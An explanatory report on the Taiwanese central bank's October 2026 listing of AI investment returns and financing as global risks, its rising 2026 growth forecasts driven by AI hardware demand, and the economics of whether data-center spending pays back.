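# Taiwan's central bank and the risks of AI investment and financing, October 2026

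## What did Taiwan's central bank say in October 2026?

On 28 October 2026 Taiwan's central bank told the country's legislature that uncertain returns on investment in artificial intelligence (AI), and the way companies are financing that investment, were among the main uncertainties for the world economy. The bank also put Taiwan's economic growth in 2026 at 11.48%, on the strength of demand for AI hardware (the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment that companies use to train and run AI models). That demand comes from the same investment whose returns are uncertain.

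### The bank and its business report

The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan), led by Governor Yang Chin-long, issues the New Taiwan dollar, sets the benchmark interest rates and intervenes in the currency market when it judges trading disorderly. The central bank (2025) told legislators a year earlier that its legal aims are to promote financial stability, keep banking sound and keep the currency's value stable at home and abroad. It may also support economic development, but only as far as those aims allow.

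The first aim explains why the central bank pays attention to how American technology companies borrow. Its yearly Financial Stability Report, *金融穩定報告* (2026), opens by explaining that the bank acts as lender of last resort in an emergency. The rest of the time, the bank looks for weak points in the financial system and the wider economy so that regulators and investors can respond before trouble starts.

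The bank's board meets in March, June, September and December to set interest rates. After each meeting, the bank publishes new forecasts and papers on current public concerns. Most of its remarks on AI have appeared in these publications.

A business report, by contrast, serves to hold the bank accountable to the legislature. It is the governor's written account to the Finance Committee of the economy at home and abroad, and of what the bank has done with monetary, credit and currency policy since the previous legislative session. Legislators then question the governor, but the board makes no decisions there. The October 2025 edition ran to about forty pages before its appendix. Six of those pages covered the world economy and one listed global uncertainties. Much of the rest dealt with mortgage lending, the exchange rate, mobile payments and a redesign of the banknotes.

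SETN's *台股交投熱絡！央行：資金需求上揚 M2年增率6.62%逼近年底高點* (2026), a Taiwanese news site's account of the bank's 2026 submission, led with domestic news. AI demand and a busy stock market had pushed up borrowing, foreign investors had taken large sums out of the country, and the bank had supported the currency and eased some of its limits on mortgages. (SETN ran the piece on the afternoon of 27 October, but the submission was dated the 28th, so reporters evidently had the text before the session.) According to SETN's *「楊金龍防線」破防* (2026), legislators at the session pressed Governor Yang on the weakness of the New Taiwan dollar and on whether AI would push up consumer prices. Yang answered that supply and demand set the exchange rate, and that AI had only a limited effect on consumer prices. He did not go to parliament to sound the alarm about an AI crash.

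### Growth, forecasts and capital spending

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period, minus the materials and services used up in production. The growth rate is the yearly change in GDP after removing the effect of price changes. At a rate of 11.48%, Taiwan would produce about a ninth more in 2026 than in 2025, which is very fast growth for a rich economy.

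In October 2025 the central bank expected growth of 2.68% for 2026. It first published the 11.48% forecast on 17 September 2026, about six weeks before the hearing. The official forecast, which comes from the government's statistics agency, the Directorate-General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics (DGBAS), and not from the central bank, has since risen above that figure.

Capital spending is money that a company spends on long-lived assets, such as data centers and the servers inside them. The company pays at the start, and any income arrives over the following years. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta buy most AI hardware, and they are betting that future revenue will justify each new data center. The Taiwanese firms that supply them make their sales now, and those sales count towards Taiwan's GDP in 2026 even if the data centers never earn back their cost.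 The bank could therefore publish a very strong growth forecast and doubt the returns on AI investment without contradicting itself.

### How much the listing commits the bank to

The bank said little about the risks of AI investment and financing. It listed them among the main uncertainties, but it gave no probability and did not forecast a crash, so it will not have been wrong if AI investment turns out to be very profitable. Its 11.48% forecast would be hard to reconcile with a collapse in AI spending before the end of the year.

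In the preface to its Financial Stability Report, the central bank cautioned that the risks the report describes will not necessarily materialize. The caveat covers only that report, but the bank's much shorter list of risks for legislators is probably not a firmer prediction.

The October 2025 business report gives a better idea of what being on the list means. The central bank said only that it would keep watching how the listed uncertainties developed. Later in the report, it listed what it would consider when adjusting monetary policy. These were American tariffs, how fast other major economies changed their policies, a slowdown in China, and uncertainties such as geopolitical conflict and extreme weather. AI was not on this second list. So at that point the bank regarded AI as something that might hurt the world economy, but did not single it out as a factor that might change Taiwanese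 interest rates.

The listing is still somewhat informative, because such lists are short and leave out many worries. Inclusion means the bank thinks the matter is big enough to affect the whole world economy, and legislators can later ask the governor what the bank did about it.

### The list of October 2025

The list that the central bank gave the Finance Committee on 23 October 2025 had four entries:

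1. American trade policy and its effects.
2. Diverging policies among the major central banks, together with rising fiscal risks.
3. Excessive optimism about AI, together with climate change.
4. Weak domestic demand and overproduction in China.

The third entry oddly pairs AI with another subject, which suggests that the bank did not yet think AI warranted its own entry. The bank said in a few lines that optimism about the AI industry was feeding a technology-centered investment boom and pushing up share prices. If productivity and profits later fell short of expectations, it said, financial markets could swing sharply and drag down economic growth.

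Before October 2026, the bank had already said that AI profits might disappoint, though it had classed this under investor sentiment. Its 2025 entry did not mention financing, including who was lending, on what terms, or what would happen to the lenders. Adding financing broadened the bank's concern about share prices to include credit. When a company pays for a data center out of its own profits, a disappointing return may hurt only its shareholders, but when it borrows the money, the lender can lose too, and so can whoever funded the lender.

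Below its 2025 list of risks, the bank cited recent outlooks from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bank for International Settlements. So when the bank names the same risk as the IMF, its view is not a fully independent second opinion. Its forecasts for the world economy came from the commercial forecaster S&P Global Market Intelligence, which then expected world growth of 2.7% in 2025 and 2.6% in 2026, with inflation of 3.3% and 3.1%.

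### The warnings in between

Between the two October reports, the bank discussed AI at every quarterly meeting and on a few other occasions. It began on 18 December 2025 with *央行理監事會後記者會參考資料* (2025), a set of background papers for the press conference after its board meeting. In them, the bank noted that the AI boom had sent technology-heavy stock markets soaring and prompted talk of a bubble, and it offered an analysis in response. In the slides for the same meeting, the central bank (2025) announced a comparison with the causes of the dot-com bubble, the run-up in internet shares that collapsed in 2000.

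After its March 2026 meeting, the bank itself said it was an open question whether the cloud companies could profit from their heavy investment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Central bank warns of Middle East risks but upbeat on AI-driven growth* (2026). The remark came at the end of a more optimistic passage, in which the bank expected the same companies' capital spending to further lift Taiwan's exports and private investment. The bank was most worried about the war in Iran, which threatened energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz.

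The business report of 30 March 2026 had the same emphasis. In it, the central bank (2026) credited AI and other new technologies with returning world manufacturing to growth, and blamed new American tariffs and the war for the worse outlook. S&P Global had just cut its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.3 percentage points, to 2.6%, and raised its inflation forecast by 0.4 points, to 3.2%. AI was supporting growth in the baseline for the world economy, and the danger was that this support would fail.

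The central bank gave its fullest warning in May, in its Financial Stability Report. The chapter on the economic environment, *影響金融體系之總體環境* (2026), lists high valuations in the AI industry among the things that could make the global financial system more fragile, alongside rising energy prices, the ties between governments and the banks that hold their debt, and the rapid growth of stablecoins and non-bank financial firms. High valuations assume large future profits. Following the IMF, the bank observed that American shares had become more volatile since November 2025 as doubts grew about AI profits. By one standard measure, the market was more concentrated in a few companies than during the dot-com bubble. The bank wrote that sentiment might reverse abruptly if profits could not support the prices.

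In the same chapter the bank discussed financing, which its list seven months earlier had left out. It described "circular financing", in which one company invests in another that then buys the first company's products. In its example, the chip designer Nvidia took a stake in the cloud provider CoreWeave, which then bought Nvidia's chips. The bank objected mainly to the opacity of these arrangements, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who owns what, or how much of a company's revenue reflects real demand from final customers. It added that AI infrastructure depends heavily on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets, and that investors had recently been pulling money out of private credit funds. If private credit became unavailable, AI investment could slow.

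A separate box in the chapter gave more detail on debt that companies keep off their balance sheets. But the central bank judged there that the big technology companies and chip suppliers remained financially sound and had plenty of cash, and that the risks in the AI supply chain were still manageable. It announced only that it would keep monitoring the industry and share its research with Taiwan's other financial regulators. The central bank was describing possible problems that it did not think were occurring at the time. Even so, the chapter covers both parts of the October 2026 statement, returns and financing, in far more detail than would fit in a line of a list.

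Over the summer the bank focused more on risks within Taiwan. On 18 June, with Taiwanese share prices surging, Yang said that technology companies really were making money and that the economy's fundamentals were solid, but that the expansion of credit needed watching, according to *楊金龍談台股* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). Two days later, CNA's *央行：台灣躍升AI供應鏈樞紐 產業集中隱藏3大風險* (2026) described the bank's warning about three risks of Taiwan's dependence on one industry, including sharper swings in the business cycle and a worse distribution of income.

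On 9 July the Finance Committee called Yang in to give a special report, in which the central bank (2026) set out its medium- and long-term responses to risks in shares, inflation, the currency and housing. Under questioning, Yang admitted being worried about high valuations in the AI industry and said the main aim was to stop credit from expanding too far, according to SETN's *AI千金股泡沫隱憂* (2026). This credit was mostly Taiwanese and separate from the borrowing behind American data centers, though a fall in AI shares could hurt both sets of lenders.

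The bank's last statements before the October report came on 17 September, the day it published its growth forecast of 11.48%. According to *Taiwan central bank warns market stability hinges on AI monetization* (Chuang, 2026), the bank said the technology's long-term economic benefits and effect on financial markets would depend on whether AI earned money. It also urged Taiwanese companies to adopt AI faster. Focus Taiwan's *AI-driven inflation manageable* (2026) reports that the bank considered inflation from the AI boom manageable and said wider use of AI should raise productivity and eventually ease pressure on prices. The bank supported the technology but was unsure whether buyers of AI hardware could earn enough from it, and its growth forecast depended on their continued purchases.

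## Where does the forecast of 11.48% growth come from?

In December 2025, the central bank expected Taiwan's economy to grow 3.67% in 2026. It then raised the forecast three times in nine months, to 11.48%, mainly because cloud companies kept spending more on AI hardware than it had assumed. Even the latest forecast now looks too low, since DGBAS expects 13.28%.

### How growth divides into parts

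Statisticians can split GDP by the kind of spending that pays for it:

GDP = private consumption + government consumption + investment + exports − imports

Private consumption is what households buy. Investment, which official tables call capital formation, covers factories, machines, research and changes in stocks of unsold goods. Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other items include things made abroad, and GDP counts only what Taiwan produces.

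To find how much each part adds to growth, economists multiply its weight in the economy by its growth rate:

contribution (percentage points) = share of last year's GDP × growth rate

In June 2026, the central bank forecast growth of 9.45%. It expected exports to grow 20.05% after removing price changes, and its figures imply that exports equaled about 73.6% of GDP in 2025. Multiplying the two gives 14.75 percentage points, which is more than the whole forecast. But exports count at their full price, including any foreign parts, so imports have to be subtracted. That removes 9.69 points and leaves about 5.05 from net exports. Private consumption was about 43.4% of GDP and the bank expected it to grow 3.43%, which gives 1.49 points. Investment added 2.28 points and government consumption 0.62, and the four contributions sum to 9.45 apart from rounding.

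By September the mix had probably shifted towards spending inside Taiwan. The 11.05% forecast that DGBAS published on 14 August is a rough guide, because it came with a breakdown. According to 卡優新聞網's *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (2026), the agency expected exports to grow 21.28%, imports 21.15%, private investment 11.58% and private consumption 4.76%. Using the shares implied by the central bank's figures, net exports would contribute roughly 4.2 percentage points, private investment 2.5 and private consumption 2.1. Government spending and inventories would supply most of the rest. This only approximates the bank's own September breakdown, but it shows fairly clearly that exports were growing faster than the bank had expected in June, while net exports were adding less because imports had sped up even more.

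Some of those imports were machines for new factories. When a chipmaker buys a machine from abroad, investment rises by the price of the machine and imports rise by the same amount, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Taiwan gains from the building work, from locally made equipment and later from what the factory produces. The split between investment and net exports is therefore less informative than it looks. A boom in imported equipment raises investment and lowers net exports, though both depend on the same foreign orders.

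### From cloud orders to household spending

The growth starts with the budgets of four American companies. According to the central bank's *Domestic Economic and Inflation Outlook (2026 Q1)* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made $413.2 billion of capital spending in 2025, 93.5% more than the year before. In March the bank expected them to spend between $630 billion and $670 billion in 2026. By June the upper figure was $725 billion. In September brokers expected $786.4 billion from the five largest cloud companies, as reported by 黃 (2026), in *AI火力全開！上修台灣GDP今年估值11.6%、明年「保5」 國泰台大曝央行下一步*. (With a fifth company included, that total is not directly comparable.)

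Much of this money pays for chips and servers that Taiwanese companies sell. In April 2026 their export orders for electronics and for information and communication products were 63.5% higher than a year earlier. But a Taiwanese company can make the goods for an order at a factory abroad, and then most of their value does not count towards Taiwan's GDP. The central bank put the share made in Taiwan at over 60% for electronic products, which include chips. For information and communication products, which include servers, the share was 29.9% in the first four months of 2026, up from 25.9% in 2025. So GDP can rise if companies make more of the products in Taiwan, even if orders stay the same.

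Export values also overstate the boom's contribution to growth because they include price increases. In the third quarter of 2026, goods exports measured in US dollars rose 44.63% from a year earlier. Exports of goods and services, adjusted for price changes, rose 21.65%, according to 黃 (2026), in *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*. DGBAS noted that shortages of memory and of substrates (the boards that chips are mounted on) had pushed prices up. Higher prices raise the sellers' profits, but only the extra volume counts toward the 11.48%.

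The shortages also encouraged companies to build. Many buyers of AI hardware have paid in advance or signed long contracts to reserve production, which makes a new factory less risky for the supplier. The chipmaker TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026 (some of it outside Taiwan), and in June the central bank thought the upper end more likely. Three companies that package and test chips planned to invest up to NT$368.7 billion. In June the bank forecast that private investment would grow 7.12% in the third quarter, but it grew 24.44%.

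Profits reach households more slowly, through the higher dividends, bonuses and wages that the bank expected companies to pay in 2026 after doing well in 2025. The bank also expected rising share prices to make people more willing to spend, and heavy trading raised the fees that households pay to brokers, which count as consumption. Not all of this comes from AI, because the government had also raised the minimum wage and cut some taxes. Private consumption grew 5.5% in the third quarter, which is strong by Taiwan's recent standards, but spending abroad grew 15.54% and spending at home 4.85%. Spending abroad raises imports as much as consumption, so it doesn't add to GDP, as the central bank pointed out.

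In the third quarter, investment contributed 6.41 of the 14.39 percentage points of growth, and net exports contributed 4.84. Households and government together contributed the remaining 3.1 points, approximately. AI money reaches Taiwanese consumers, but their spending is still a minor part of the boom.

### Four forecasts in nine months

| Published | Growth forecast for 2026 | Change from previous forecast (points) | Main reasons for the change |
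|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | 3.67% | +0.99 | More cloud spending and investment at home |
| 19 March 2026 | 7.28% | +3.61 | Higher cloud budgets, factory expansion, lower American tariffs |
| 18 June 2026 | 9.45% | +2.17 | A strong first quarter, still higher cloud budgets, more investment and consumption |
| 17 September 2026 | 11.48% | +2.03 | AI demand, after a strong first half |

(Some news reports, such as TaiwanPlus' *Central Bank Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Growth Forecast to 9.45%* (2026), give the March forecast as 7.25%, but the bank's own document has 7.28%.)

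The March revision was the largest, partly because the bank had underestimated growth at the end of 2025. In December it expected the economy to grow 7.69% in the fourth quarter. By March the official figure was 12.65%, so 2026 began from a much higher level than the bank had assumed. American courts had also struck down the tariffs announced in 2025, and the temporary replacement added 10% to normal import duties, instead of the 20% Taiwan had faced. The bank raised its forecast despite the outbreak of war in Iran.

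By June, the bank knew that the economy had grown 14.55% in the first quarter, more than the 11.56% it had forecast in March. In September it raised its full-year forecast from 9.45% to 11.48%, and SETN reports that it credited the AI industry for the revision. About a third of the increase comes from DGBAS raising its growth figures for the first two quarters to 15.43% and 12.93%. The rest comes from the bank's greater optimism about the second half of the year. It had expected growth of 6.50% in those six months, and the new full-year forecast implies about 9%.

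The quarterly forecasts show what the bank kept getting wrong:

| Quarter | 2025 result | Forecast for 2026, December | Forecast for 2026, March | Forecast for 2026, June | Latest DGBAS figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.54% | 6.26% | 11.56% | 14.55% (result) | 15.44% |
| Second | 7.71% | 4.48% | 8.73% | 11.02% | 13.31% |
| Third | 8.42% | 2.00% | 7.03% | 9.09% | 14.39% |
| Fourth | 12.95% | 2.25% | 2.60% | 4.12% | 10.42% (forecast) |

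Each time, the bank accepted that the boom had been stronger than it had thought, then assumed that it was about to level off. This is easier to see in seasonally adjusted quarterly growth, expressed as a yearly rate, which was 28.71% in the last quarter of 2025. In June the bank expected 2.68%, 1.07% and 5.41% for the remaining quarters of 2026. In December it had expected GDP to shrink slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but GDP that quarter turned out to be 14.39% higher than a year before.

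This assumption was defensible. Capital spending that has nearly doubled in one year does not usually keep rising at that speed, and in late 2025 the bank could cite a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that eight large cloud companies would spend 40% more in 2026. The companies then announced bigger budgets. For the four American companies, the bank used an increase of 52% to 62% in March and 75% in June. The bank seems to have had no way to predict these announcements, so it changed its forecast after they came out.

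Other forecasters also underestimated growth in 2026. The central bank's *Taiwan's Economic Growth Forecasts by Major Institutions* (2025) lists twelve forecasts as of December 2025, including the bank's own, which was higher than most. They ranged from 1.90% to 4.50% and averaged 3.39%. Even the highest was less than half of what DGBAS now expects. Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national research academy, forecast 3.71% and expected the delayed effects of American tariffs and comparison with a strong 2025 to hold growth back. A team at the financial group Cathay had earlier forecast only 2% for similar reasons, according to Taiwan News (2025).

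By June, the average of the fourteen forecasts listed in the central bank's *Taiwan's Economic Growth Forecasts by Major Institutions* (2026) had risen to 8.81%. They ranged from S&P Global Market Intelligence's 5.64% to Goldman Sachs's 10.30%, all below 11.48%.

When forecasters all err in the same direction, they are probably relying on the same information, which here was mostly the cloud companies' published plans. The companies raised those plans, so the forecasts were too low. If the companies cut their plans, forecasts made the same way would probably be too high, and the forecasters would find out at about the same time as everyone else.

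### Other forecasts, and the year so far

By late summer the main forecasts were close together. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research (TIER) forecast 10.38% in July and Academia Sinica forecast 10.16%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TIER raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.38%* (2026). TIER also thought growth had become better balanced, with domestic demand now contributing as much as foreign demand. The Asian Development Bank forecast 11%. In August DGBAS raised its forecast by 1.41 percentage points from May to 11.05%, which would have been the fastest growth since 1987, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026).

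On 14 September, three days before the central bank's revision, Cathay and National Taiwan University raised their joint forecast from 10.1% to 11.6%. Unlike most of the other forecasters, they also gave a range. *AI帶動出口暢旺 國泰台大產學：上修今年GDP增長預估至11.6％* (巫, 2026) reports that the team saw an 80% chance of growth between 10% and 13%. Its previous range was 7.8% to 12.8%, so the main change was that the team considered weaker growth less likely. The central bank's 11.48% is well within the new range.

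On 27 November DGBAS raised its 2026 growth forecast by 2.23 percentage points to 13.28%, which is above the Cathay team's 80% range. That would be Taiwan's fastest growth since 1978, when the economy grew 13.56%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). Growth that high would not discredit the Cathay team's method, since an 80% range should miss one time in five, but it would mean one more forecast that was too low.

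The agency raised its full-year growth forecast so much in three months because third-quarter growth came in at 14.39%, compared with the 11.42% it had forecast in August, and because it nearly doubled its fourth-quarter forecast, from 5.37% to 10.42%. 卡優新聞網's *經濟成長率大幅上調 今年破13％明年6.51％* (2026) reports that the agency expects fourth-quarter goods exports to be worth $277.1 billion, 47.88% more than a year earlier, and goods imports to rise even faster. For the whole year, it expects private investment to grow 14.90%, up from 11.58% in the August forecast, and exports to grow 23.96%, up from 21.28%. Its forecast for private consumption hardly changed.

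The central bank's figure has therefore gone out of date quickly. Growth over the first three quarters was 14.36%, so fourth-quarter growth would have to drop to about 4% for the full-year figure to be 11.48%. Even if fourth-quarter output only matched that of a year earlier, the economy would still grow by about 10.4% in 2026. Most of the forecast growth has already happened, so a sudden cut in AI orders in December would have little effect on growth in 2026 and would instead reduce it in 2027.

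### Why forecasts for 2027 are lower

For 2027, DGBAS expects growth of 6.51% and the Cathay team expects 5.1%. Forecasters often attribute such a drop to the base effect. A strong year sets a high base for comparison, which lowers the next year's growth rate even if the economy keeps expanding.

For example, if GDP in the last quarter of 2024 is set at 100, growth of 12.95% took it to about 113 a year later. To grow 10.42% from there, it has to reach about 124.7 in the last quarter of 2026. The growth rate falls by about 2.5 percentage points, although the economy adds almost as much output as it did the year before (11.8 compared with 12.95).

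The base effect, though often cited, explains only about one and a half points of the nearly seven-point fall in growth that DGBAS expects for 2027. If GDP in 2025 is 100, growth of 13.28% brings it to about 113.3 in 2026. Adding the same amount again in 2027 would mean growth of about 11.7%. DGBAS expects 6.51%, which means adding only about 7.4. The rest of the fall therefore comes from its forecast that the economy will add less output in 2027 than in 2026.

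That judgment still assumes that the AI boom continues. DGBAS expects exports to grow 11.67% after adjusting for price changes, and goods exports to reach $1.11 trillion, 18.63% more than in 2026. Fixed investment (investment other than changes in inventories) would grow 4.7%. Private consumption would grow 3.00%, helped somewhat by the government's planned cash handouts to residents. In August the agency acknowledged that the cloud companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was shrinking, but it still expected them to spend more in 2027 because it saw no change in AI's long-term growth.

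In August the agency named four uncertainties for Taiwan's growth, the first being whether American cloud companies would change their capital spending. In November it added tighter American controls on AI exports and stricter local rules prompted by opposition to data centers, which could delay construction or raise its cost. Because forecasts for 2026 were all so far off, the figure of 6.51% is best read as an estimate of growth if cloud spending keeps rising at a slower pace, and not as a measure of how likely that is.

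### Who gains from the growth

The growth rate covers the whole economy, so it would be the same whether the extra income went to everyone or to a few shareholders. In the third quarter, output grew 21.39% from a year earlier in manufacturing, 21.77% in wholesale and retail trade, and 18.96% in finance and insurance, but only 4.32% in construction and 1.49% in hotels and restaurants. Revenue at brokers and other securities firms rose 76.79% because the stock market was busy. Economists call this pattern a K-shaped economy, in which some industries grow quickly while others stagnate or shrink.

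Household incomes are available only for 2025, but that was already a boom year, when the economy grew 8.76%. Average disposable income per household rose 3.9%, to NT$1.21 million. The median, the income of the household in the middle, rose 3.4%, to NT$1.018 million. After adjusting for household size, average income per person rose 7.4% and the median 3.2%. An average that rises faster than the median usually means that people with higher incomes gained the most. But 卡優新聞網 also reports that the official ratio between the incomes of rich and poor households fell slightly, to 6.17, so not all the figures point to rising inequality.

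DGBAS expects GDP per person to reach $46,767 in 2026 and to pass $50,000 for the first time in 2027. GDP per person is output divided by population, and it includes profits that companies keep or pay to foreign shareholders. The typical Taiwanese household's income will not rise by anything close to 13% this year.

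## Why might AI investment fail to pay back?

Buyers of AI hardware have only a few years to earn their money back before newer equipment makes theirs uncompetitive. AI revenue grew faster up to mid-2026 than most forecasters expected, but was still small compared with what the cloud companies were spending. Economists use the term "return uncertainty" for the doubt about whether revenue will catch up with spending. Much of that doubt comes from not knowing how long chips will keep their value and whether AI use will grow faster than AI prices fall.

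### What a data center has to earn

In December 2025, the central bank cited an estimate that each gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion, including chips, land and buildings. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Each year the owner of a data center earns:

income after running costs = capacity × share in use × price per unit − running costs

Capacity is the most computing the equipment can supply, measured, for example, in processor-hours (one chip working for one hour). Running costs include electricity, staff and repairs.

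This income has to repay the purchase cost and also cover the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. A company that pays out of its own profits still has a cost of capital, because its shareholders could have had the cash. The income has to arrive within the equipment's useful life, which ends when the equipment fails or no longer earns more than it costs to run. If income is the same every year, the owner breaks even at:

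required yearly income = purchase cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A $10 billion cluster with a cost of capital of 8% and a useful life of five years has to earn about $2.5 billion a year after running costs to pay back the investment. If it lasts only three years, it has to earn about $3.9 billion a year.

| Useful life | Required income at 8% | Required income at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.9 billion | $4.2 billion |
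| 4 years | $3.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 5 years | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

Losing two years of useful life hurts the owner much more than a rise in the cost of capital from 8% to 12%.

Suppose the $10 billion buys 200,000 processors and the building space for them, and that running costs are $600 million a year. If customers use 70% of the capacity, the owner sells about 1.23 billion processor-hours a year and has to charge about $2.53 for each to break even over five years. If customers use only half the capacity, the break-even price rises to $3.54. If they use 70% but the chips last three years, it is $3.65, so an owner could keep a data center busy for years and still lose money.

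The example somewhat overstates the required income, because land, buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. If $3 billion of the $10 billion were spent on assets that last twenty years, the required income would fall to about $2.1 billion with five-year chips and $3.0 billion with three-year chips.

The timing of the electricity supply matters more than its price. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fifth of a gigawatt running all year costs about $123 million, or 4% of the revenue the owner needs. But the central bank also warned in December that power supply might fall short of what data centers need. If chips sit idle for a year until they can be connected to the grid, they lose a year of useful life, and the cluster would have to earn about $3.3 billion a year over the remaining four years, instead of $2.5 billion a year over five.

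### How spending compares with revenue

By the central bank's count, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of about $147.5 billion in 2023 and $213.5 billion in 2024. This jumped to $413.2 billion in 2025, and they plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. In September, brokers expected the five largest cloud companies to spend far more than the $602 billion that TrendForce had forecast ten months earlier for eight companies, including three Chinese ones. But those eight companies cut their spending by 3% in 2023, before increasing it by 60% in 2024.

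If their 2026 spending reached the upper end of their plans, the four American companies would spend about $1.14 trillion over 2025 and 2026. To recover that at an 8% cost of capital, they would need to earn about $285 billion a year after running costs if the assets last five years, or about $442 billion a year if they last three. Some of the spending serves ordinary cloud computing and other business, but even if that share were a quarter, the AI part would need to earn about $214 billion a year over five years.

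OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known sellers of AI, had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored recent AI forecasts. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

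The difference between $285 billion and $100 billion is not itself a loss. Cloud companies also earn money from AI that doesn't pass through OpenAI or Anthropic, by selling their own models, improving their advertising and renting computing to other firms. But the developers must also pay staff and other costs, so they cannot pass all their revenue to the cloud companies, and revenue "after running costs" is a stricter measure than revenue. Together, these corrections probably don't close the gap. The spending makes sense only if AI revenue grows to several times its mid-2026 level.

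The growth rate of revenue therefore matters more than its current level. If the two developers' revenue doubled every year from July 2026, it would reach $400 billion by July 2028. If it grew 40% a year, which would be fast for most industries, it would reach only $274 billion by July 2029, when chips bought in 2025 would be about four years old.

This is why a report about one company's growth rate can worry investors across the industry. In December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) described a loss of momentum at OpenAI. Revenue can still be rising when its growth rate stagnates, and the industry as a whole may not have slowed if OpenAI lost customers to rivals. But OpenAI has unusually large plans. According to the central bank, it signed a letter of intent in 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and agreed to buy 6 gigawatts from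 the chip designer AMD. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the two plans would cost about $800 billion over several years. If all the equipment lasted five years, they would need to bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs. A letter of intent is not a firm order, so OpenAI might respond to slower growth by building less, which would leave its suppliers with the shortfall.

### What falling prices do to revenue

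The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of what a model can do) has been falling about 13-fold a year. If sellers pass that saving on, customers have to buy about 13 times as much AI of the same quality each year to keep revenue from falling.

Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand (e), the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant, a 13-fold price cut multiplies revenue by 13^(e − 1), so revenue rises by 67% if e is 1.2 and falls by 40% if e is 0.8. A fairly small difference in how customers respond can therefore turn a large rise in revenue into a large fall, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI over several years.

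The price elasticity of demand is probably above 1. At lower prices, companies can give AI tasks that were previously too expensive, such as checking every document instead of a sample, or letting an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) try a problem twenty times. Customers also move to better models instead of buying last year's quality at a lower price, so the average price they pay falls by much less than 13-fold. Revenue grew up to mid-2026 while prices were collapsing, which is hard to explain if demand responds only weakly to price.

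That evidence is about sellers' total revenue, but the owner of an existing data center can still lose revenue as newer chips improve. AI gets cheaper partly because better software gets more work out of the same chip and partly because new chips do more work per dollar. Better software helps old chips as much as new ones, so only the improvement in chips makes old ones worth less. Suppose software improves 4-fold in a year and chips 3.25-fold, which together cut the price of a unit of AI work to a thirteenth. An old chip then produces four times as much at a thirteenth of the price, so its revenue falls by 69%. If the whole 13-fold improvement came from software, the old chip's revenue would stay the same.

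The market value of AI chips falls more slowly while chips are scarce, because customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. A shortage is therefore a poor time to judge a chip's useful life, since five-year-old chips may be fully booked today but nearly worthless once supply catches up.

If income declines over time, the owner also needs much more of it early on. If the $10 billion cluster's income after running costs fell by 30% every year, it would have to start at about $4.3 billion to break even over five years, and would be only about $1.0 billion in the fifth. With the same rate of decline, a company that earned $2.5 billion in the first year would lose a large part of its investment, even if it assumed it was on course to break even.

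### The best arguments of optimists and doubters

Optimists can point out that forecasts of a leveling off in AI revenue or capital spending have so far been wrong, often by a wide margin. Buyers of AI hardware have also been paying in advance to reserve production, which they would be unlikely to do if their existing data centers were half empty. The required income of $285 billion is less than 0.3% of annual world output, which is well over $100 trillion. If AI raises the productivity of office work by even a few percent, it will create much more value than that.

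The main risk is that AI's value to users may not become revenue for its suppliers. Competition pushes prices down towards cost, so a technology can be worth trillions to its users while its suppliers earn little. AI developers are especially vulnerable because a rival can soon match last year's best model at a fraction of the price. They can charge more only while their models are better than their rivals', and keeping that lead requires more computing.

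Doubters also say that sensible companies might overspend together because they are competing for market dominance. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, argued in June 2026 that this competition was driving the investment boom, according to *全球央行迎宏观调控新课题，潘功胜、IMF总裁共议AI挑战* (杜, 2026). The BIS also warned that investors might pull out quickly if productivity gains came late.

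Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $500 billion that only one can win. If each correctly estimates its chances at 20%, none will spend more than $100 billion, and together they will at worst break even. But if each thinks it has a 30% chance, they may spend $150 billion each, or $750 billion in total, on a market worth $500 billion. They might overspend even with realistic expectations if each fears that a rival's AI would destroy its existing business in search or software. Doubling its budget may then be the right choice for each company, and outsiders can infer little from that choice about the average return.

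The optimists have better evidence about demand, because customers are buying much more AI than almost anyone predicted. The doubters have a stronger case about profits. Even if use is high and chips are scarce, the equipment can earn poor returns over its lifetime, and it is too early to tell whether the large purchases of 2026 will pay off.

### The bank's September paper on AI revenue

According to Chuang, the central bank's paper of 17 September 2026 tied both AI's long-term economic benefits and its effect on financial markets to monetization, or turning AI into revenue.

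The claim about financial markets follows from the central bank's December 2025 papers, which described AI's final uses and business models as immature. Share prices could fall if the cloud companies' revenue disappointed investors. If AI then still did not earn enough, the companies would cut capital spending, and Taiwan's chip and server makers might ship less. The bank had this sequence in mind nine months before it made monetization its main theme.

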